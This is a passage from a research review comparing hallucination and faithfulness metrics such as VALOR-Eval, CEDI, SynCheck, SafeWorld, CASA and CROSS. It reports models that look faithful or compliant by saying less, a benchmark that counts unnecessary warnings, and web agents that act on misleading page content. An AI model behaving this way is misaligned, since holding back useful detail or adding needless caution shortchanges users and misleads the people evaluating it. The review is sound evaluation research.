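These correlations are very high, but they come from one model and from at most 50 images per group. The lowest are for position, where descriptions are longer and more complicated. GPT-4V wrote much fuller descriptions than InstructBLIP, so GPT-4 may have scored them less reliably. The abstract also describes VALOR-Eval as correlating better with human judgement than existing work, but the paper reports no correlations for any other metric.

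It does compare VALOR-Eval with CHAIR in another way. The researchers annotated 20 COCO images afresh and counted how many of the invented objects each method caught, with a penalty for false alarms:

| Model | Faithfulness by CHAIR | Faithfulness by VALOR-Eval | Caught by CHAIR | Caught by VALOR-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 75.0 | 76.9 | 11% | 89% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.3 | 81.5 | 30% | 90% |
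| GPT-4V | 79.3 | 69.7 | 6% | 82% |

GPT-4V ranks as the most faithful of the three under CHAIR but the least faithful under VALOR-Eval. GPT-4V may mention many things outside CHAIR's vocabulary, which would explain the difference. The sample is only 20 images, though, and the percentages are consistent with totals of just 9, 10 and 17 invented objects. The gap is wide enough that CHAIR's weakness is probably real, but the sample is too small to show how accurate VALOR-Eval is.

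A third test compared the specially chosen images with 50 random ones from GQA. Faithfulness on objects was lower on the chosen images by 12.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, but by only 2.5 for GPT-4V and 2.0 for InstructBLIP. The chosen images also contained 1.69 more objects on average, so some of the difference may come from the extra objects rather than from the absence of objects that usually appear together. Using random images with the same number of objects would have separated the two explanations.

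### CEDI: should the questioner secure coverage?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, use VALOR-Eval's object scores in a conversational test. In their system, CEDI, GPT-4o plays a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. It asks the model being tested a series of questions based on an annotated graph of the image. Some questions are ordinary, some follow up on earlier answers, some ask about plausible objects that are absent, and some assume something false, such as what a man is eating with when there is no man.

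On 100 images, VALOR-Eval gave these averages for three models, in per cent:

| Method | Object mentions with no match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 9.8 | 27.4 |
| Conversation without the graph | 16.7 | 43.5 |
| CEDI | 22.2 | 63.1 |
| CEDI without the two kinds of trick question | 24.3 | 70.8 |

The conversations that covered more of the image also had a larger share of invented objects. Trick questions don't explain this, since VALOR-Eval's hallucination rate was higher without them, although most other graders' rates fell. Human annotators also found more errors under CEDI, marking 38% of LLaVA-1.5's sentences as containing a hallucination, compared with 18% for brief descriptions.

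Li and colleagues agree that a test should stop models from scoring well by saying little, but they argue that the questions should ensure coverage, not the grading. A short caption is meant to focus on what matters most, so it is unfair to mark it down for leaving out the background. If the questions ask about many parts of the image, a model can't avoid mistakes by leaving things out.

This is a good objection to grading short captions on coverage, but VALOR-Eval prompts models to describe everything in the image, so leaving something out is a failure to do the task. Coverage before any questions are asked also matters to people who can't see the picture and don't know what to ask about. In CEDI, coverage depends partly on the questioner. Limiting the questioner to one question per image cut coverage by 60% to 75%, so it is hard to treat the score as a measure of the model alone. CEDI seems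 the better test for an assistant that answers questions, and VALOR-Eval for a system that has to describe an image in one go.

CEDI provides no new evidence that VALOR-Eval agrees with people. Li and colleagues compared four other automatic scores with human counts of hallucinations. Their own graph-based score correlated with the human counts at 0.22 to 0.33, depending on the model, while CHAIRᵢ's correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.04. These are far below the figures in the VALOR-Eval paper, but the task was harder, since the annotators marked errors of every kind in long conversations. VALOR-Eval's faithfulness score might do much worse on those conversations than it did on InstructBLIP's descriptions.

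### Does reducing hallucination reduce coverage?

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three models. The methods change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. Hallucination and the share of real objects mentioned tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR's images and 0.70 on AMBER's. Only two methods reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing recall, and both came from members of the same team.

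Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained to prefer accurate descriptions:

| Model | CHAIRᵢ (%) | Recall of objects (%) | Object types named | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 |
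| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 |

All four invented less but also named fewer kinds of object. Description length doesn't reveal this, since RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the original but named one fewer kind of object per description.

To find out how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the original model stop earlier, until its recall fell to that of each trained version. Stopping early, with no training, reproduced 58% to 86% of the fall in CHAIRᵢ for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR on two sets of COCO images. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage at equal recall. RLAIF-V kept the largest advantage, 4.3 to 5.0 points. It was also the only one of four methods that consistently reduced hallucination in CEDI's conversations, so some of its improvement seems to be real.

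The loss of coverage can be small. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 in several similar ways. The share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%, while Cover fell from 51.7% to around 50%. They note that these totals don't show whether the models dropped true details along with the false ones.

Long and colleagues increased coverage while reducing hallucination. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on 5,000 images, each labeled for the presence or absence of 160 object types. They scored each part of a sentence separately, giving the largest reward for the first mention of a real object and penalizing invented objects and phrases that named no object. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2% and hallucination fell from 4.9% to 4.8%. On COCO, coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7% and hallucination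 fell from 15.1% to 13.4%.

Both the dense labels and the way the method assigns rewards seem to matter. With COCO's sparser labels, coverage on AMBER rose only to 66.1%. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods used the dense labels but gave one reward to the whole response, and they did worse than the untrained model on a score that combines hallucination and coverage, so the trade-off between the two depends on what the training rewards.

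Both scores can also fall together. When Li and colleagues let models see their own earlier answers, VALOR-Eval's faithfulness score fell by 5.6 points and its coverage score by 6.8, because the models tended to repeat and extend what they had already said. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the size of the trade-off in today's best models is unknown.

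### Which metrics are standard in 2026

Fazli and colleagues name CHAIR, AMBER and POPE as standard benchmarks. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. A model's caution can distort scores on this type of test too. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accepted a false statement about an image after correctly accepting a true one. One model, Fanar, had a low rate partly because it tended to reject both true and false statements.

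Researchers now often report a measure of completeness alongside CHAIR. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) also reports F1, which combines precision and recall, to identify models that merely describe less. Lee recommends comparing hallucination rates at equal recall. But Fazli and colleagues find that most studies of ways to reduce hallucination still mainly report hallucination rates.

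VALOR-Eval has not become a standard. CEDI uses only its object scores, and the studies by Fazli, Lee, Long, Alqahtani and their colleagues measure coverage with AMBER, COCO labels or both. Part of the reason is probably that AMBER is more convenient. It has 1,004 images for testing descriptions and scores them without a language model, while VALOR-Eval has 211 images and needs GPT-4 to process every description twice.

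## The authors' other work on trustworthy generation

Faithfulness is a small part of what Peng's group studies. Peng wants to "make AI agents true companions for humans" and describes AI creativity as central to that aim. The group has built systems that write long stories, sonnets and puns, tasks in which a model is supposed to invent things. Peng lists automatic evaluation as one of four research areas.

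Qiu's interests are closer to AMRFact and VALOR-Eval. Qiu studies how to evaluate AI systems rigorously "beyond surface-level metrics", how to align them with diverse cultural norms, and how to build trustworthy models that reason across text and images. With Peng, Qiu has tested caption metrics for gender bias and adapted VALOR-Eval's two scores to questions about culture and law. Peng has also worked with other UCLA researchers on detecting unfaithful sentences while a model is still generating text.

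### Gender bias in caption metrics

CLIPScore grades an image caption without comparing it to a human-written one. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how well the caption fits the image. Such models can learn stereotypes from their training data. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether these stereotypes affect the scores.

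They collected 92,049 images of people, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image came with two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". For each profession, activity or object, they calculated how often CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher, separately for images of women and of men. If the two accuracies differed significantly, they counted CLIPScore as biased on that concept.

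CLIPScore was biased on 55% of the concepts, when chance alone would produce about 5%. It was more accurate for women in images of washing, necklaces and makeup artists, and for men in images of praying, basketball and miners.

Developers also use metrics as training rewards, which can pass a metric's bias on to the model. To test this, the researchers trained FIBER, an image-captioning model, with CLIPScore as the reward. At each step, FIBER generated five captions, and the training made those with high CLIPScores more likely. When a caption with the wrong gender scores higher than the correct one, FIBER learns to make that mistake.

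The share of captions with the wrong gender rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on the researchers' own images, a small but statistically significant increase. On COCO it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. The researchers call this increase significant too in the paper's text, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely and they don't mark it as significant in the results table.

Qiu and colleagues propose adding CLIPScore to CIDEr, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a caption shares with human-written references. The combined score showed no bias on any concept. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for CLIPScore alone. When they used the combined score as the reward, FIBER's error rate on COCO was 1.3%.

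The test almost guaranteed the first of these results. Each reference caption contained the correct gender, so CIDEr always gave the correct caption a higher score. Its margin was 0.28 in one example, while in another CLIPScore scored the wrong caption only 0.03 higher, so CIDEr determines the ranking when the two scores are added. The correction also requires accurate human-written captions, which CLIPScore was designed not to need.

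Both 2024 papers acknowledge a risk of bias, which in VALOR-Eval comes from GPT-4. VALOR-Eval should be less prone to bias than CLIPScore, because GPT-4 compares a description with human annotations and doesn't judge the image itself. But if GPT-4 is biased, its matches could be too. Qiu and colleagues have since found that training video generators on human preferences strengthened social biases and made them more stable over the course of a video.

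### SynCheck: catching errors during writing

*Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes SynCheck, a tool for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. SynCheck checks each sentence as soon as the model has written it, whereas AMRFact and VALOR-Eval score finished outputs.

SynCheck combines four kinds of signal:

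- **Likelihood.** How probable were the words the model chose? Low values suggest that it lacks the necessary information.
- **Uncertainty.** How widely did the model spread its probability over possible next words? SynCheck also uses a measure of the complexity of the model's internal activity.
- **Influence of the documents.** How much do the model's word probabilities change when the documents are removed? If they hardly change, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training.
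- **Agreement in meaning.** Does the entailment-style checker AlignScore find that the documents support the sentence?

A small classifier trained on labelled sentences combines these signals into one faithfulness score. The third signal addresses a weakness Qiu and colleagues suspected in AMRFact, its reliance on facts learned in training.

Wu and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen faithful sentence higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

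The six tasks were answering questions, summarising news, describing businesses from structured data, and writing three sets of biographies. For one of the biography sets, the researchers took documents about one person and substituted the name of someone famous. A faithful biography would then be false, so a model has to ignore what it knows. The average scores for sentences by two models were:

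| Checker | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SynCheck | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.799 | 0.844 |
| MiniCheck (trained checker) | 0.803 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked to mark errors | 0.659 | 0.673 |
| Lowest word probability | 0.618 | 0.622 |

SynCheck's average is about 0.85, only two or three points above the best existing checker for each model. Most of its accuracy seems to come from AlignScore, since removing that signal reduced accuracy more than removing any of the other three. On news summaries, the task closest to AMRFact's, SynCheck barely beat MiniCheck for Llama 2 and lost to it by 4.5 points for Mistral. Another model, rather than people, labeled the biographies, so the three biography tasks partly measure agreement between automatic checkers.

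SynCheck's practical advantage is that a system can act on the score before the answer is finished. Wu and colleagues use it in a method called faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD):

1. The model writes normally until a sentence scores below 0.7, and FOD discards that sentence.
2. From there, the model writes six possible next sentences, and FOD removes any that score below 0.85.
3. FOD keeps the two drafts with the highest average scores and repeats the second step for both, with three new sentences each.
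4. It stops when a draft is complete or no candidate passes, and returns the best draft.

To evaluate the answers, the researchers split them into short claims and used another automatic checker to calculate the share that the documents supported:

| Method | Llama 2: supported | Llama 2: claims per answer | Mistral: supported | Mistral: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | 60.7% | 9.8 | 61.9% | 9.7 |
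| Refusing if any sentence scores low | 61.3% | 3.7 | 63.3% | 4.8 |
| FOD, stopping at the first bad sentence | 68.0% | 5.3 | 68.8% | 5.2 |
| Full FOD | 69.7% | 6.3 | 66.8% | 8.1 |

The paper's improvement of over 10% is relative. Full FOD raised Llama 2's score by 9.0 percentage points and Mistral's by 4.9, but on one set of biographies Mistral's score fell from 48.2% to 43.9%.

FOD's answers also contained fewer claims, 36% fewer for Llama 2 and 16% fewer for Mistral. VALOR-Eval was designed to expose this trade-off in image descriptions. To check whether FOD's answers were more faithful only because they were shorter, Wu and colleagues cut Llama 2's answers to the same number of sentences, and FOD's were still more faithful on all six tasks. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although the same number of sentences can contain different amounts of information.

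FOD needs more computing power than normal text generation because the model generates and checks six candidates at each step. It also can't correct errors in its source documents. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that faithfully follows biased sources may produce harmful claims.

### SafeWorld: the same two scores for norms and laws

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models recognise when something acceptable in one country is offensive or illegal in another. For example, a green hat is an ordinary gift in many countries but an offensive one in China, where it suggests that a man's partner is unfaithful. The benchmark has 2,342 questions about cultural norms and laws in 50 countries. Some describe a situation that breaks a particular norm, and others describe one that could cause offence in several unnamed places. Models should refuse a third group, for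 example because the user wants to impose one group's rules on another. The rest are harmless and test whether models give unnecessary warnings.

For the first two groups, Yin and colleagues adapted VALOR-Eval's scores and cited its paper. GPT-4 Turbo extracts the norms and laws that a response mentions. Let *K*ᴿ be this set, *K*ᴳ the set in the answer key, and *K*ᶠ the members of *K*ᴿ that a model with web search can verify. Then

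- faithfulness = |*K*ᴿ ∩ *K*ᴳ| / |*K*ᴿ|
- coverage = |*K*ᴿ ∩ *K*ᴳ| / |*K*ᴳ|
- factuality = |*K*ᶠ| / |*K*ᴿ|

If the key contains only the norm about green hats, a response that correctly warns against giving either green hats or clocks in China scores 100% on coverage and factuality but only 50% on faithfulness. "Faithfulness" here means agreement with an answer key that the model normally doesn't see, not with a source it was given. "Factuality" means truth about the world, unlike in the AMRFact paper. The factuality score helps to separate false statements from true ones that the key leaves out, which VALOR-Eval's faithfulness score can't do.

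Yin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, SafeWorldLM, on 45,746 pairs of good and bad responses. Like AMRFact's training data, the bad ones contained deliberate errors. Some cited the right norm but reacted in the wrong way, for instance by answering without a warning. Others reacted correctly but got the norm wrong, such as by claiming that green hats offend elders. These are some of the results, in per cent:

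| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 14.1 | 56.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 16.2 | 61.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given the correct norms | 50.7 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 33.2 |
| SafeWorldLM | 52.1 | 14.9 | 62.8 | 47.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo had generated the norms and laws behind the benchmark, but it mentioned only 38% of the relevant ones when a question didn't ask about them directly. SafeWorldLM did much better on coverage and on choosing the right kind of response. The paper describes it as ahead of both GPT models on every measure, but its faithfulness was slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's. Together with its higher coverage, this suggests that it listed more norms per answer.

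The two kinds of bad example had different effects. When the only bad examples in training were responses with the wrong norm, the model had the highest factuality of any version, 67.6%, and the lowest faithfulness, 9.6%. A model can therefore become more factually accurate while matching the answer key less often, which makes faithfulness the hardest of SafeWorld's scores to interpret.

### CASA and CROSS: web agents and images

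*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CASA, a benchmark that applies these questions to models that browse websites for a user. It covers online shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one task, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, but clocks given as gifts are associated with death there. Awareness coverage is the share of such requests where the agent's response acknowledges the problem. A second test puts the agent on a page full of unsuitable products or misleading comments, and the violation rate measures how often the agent uses them.

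| Model | Awareness in chat (shopping / forums) | Awareness as an agent | Violations as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% / 57% | 8% / 8% | 46% / 57% |
| GPT-4 | 22% / 47% | 5% / 6% | 35% / 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% / 51% | 12% / 9% | 25% / 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% / 41% | 9% / 5% | 36% / 15% |

The abstract reports awareness below 10% and violations above 40%. The awareness figure is roughly right, but the violation figure holds mainly on forums. The drop in performance between chat and agent settings is more informative, since the same models often recognised a problem in conversation but did not respond to it when browsing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents focus on keywords needed for the task.

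Better instructions and examples raised GPT-3.5's awareness in shopping from 12% to 45%. But its violation rate on forums rose from 48% to 62%, and it became less helpful with acceptable requests. The evidence that the automatic scores match human judgement is weak, because Qiu and colleagues compared only ten results per measure and the correlation was about 0.51 for two of the four measures.

*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROSS, a benchmark that takes norms from SafeWorld and CASA and pairs each question with a picture that reveals the problem. For example, a user asks where to buy the glass items in a photograph as a gift for a colleague in Iran. The photograph shows wine glasses, and alcohol is illegal there. The benchmark has 1,284 questions in 14 languages, but only 321 are originals, and GPT-4o produced the rest by rewriting or translating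 them. GPT-4o also judges, yes or no, whether each response recognises the norm, explains it, complies with it and gives useful advice.

On the English questions based on CASA, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 21 models, recognised the norm in 61.8% of cases and complied with it in 60.6%. The abstract gives 37.7% for compliance, but that is the score for explanation. On the harder questions from SafeWorld, the model recognised the norm in 40.3% of cases and complied in 42.5%.

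A model can score well on compliance by saying little, as it can on faithfulness when describing images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 9% of the norms but complied with 28%, a higher compliance score than GPT-4o's. Qiu and colleagues read its responses and found that it often failed to recognise what was in the picture and so avoided risky suggestions by default. Scoring recognition separately reveals this problem, much as scoring coverage does in VALOR-Eval.

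Training GPT-4o on 1,094 good responses raised its recognition from 20% to 80% and its compliance from 26% to 81%, but lowered its score on a general test of image understanding by 5.6 points. GPT-4o had written those responses to satisfy the same four criteria it later used as the judge, so some of the gain may come from learning the judge's criteria. Training on pairs of good and deliberately flawed responses raised recognition less, to 46%, but lowered the general test score by only 1.1 points.

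Two later projects are less closely related to the original scores. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that six vision-language models were easier to persuade with images and text together than with text alone, especially of misinformation. *MMGR* (2025), by Qiu, Peng, Zefan Cai and others, tests whether generated images and videos solve a problem correctly. It found that video models were weak on puzzles such as Sudoku even when their output looked convincing.
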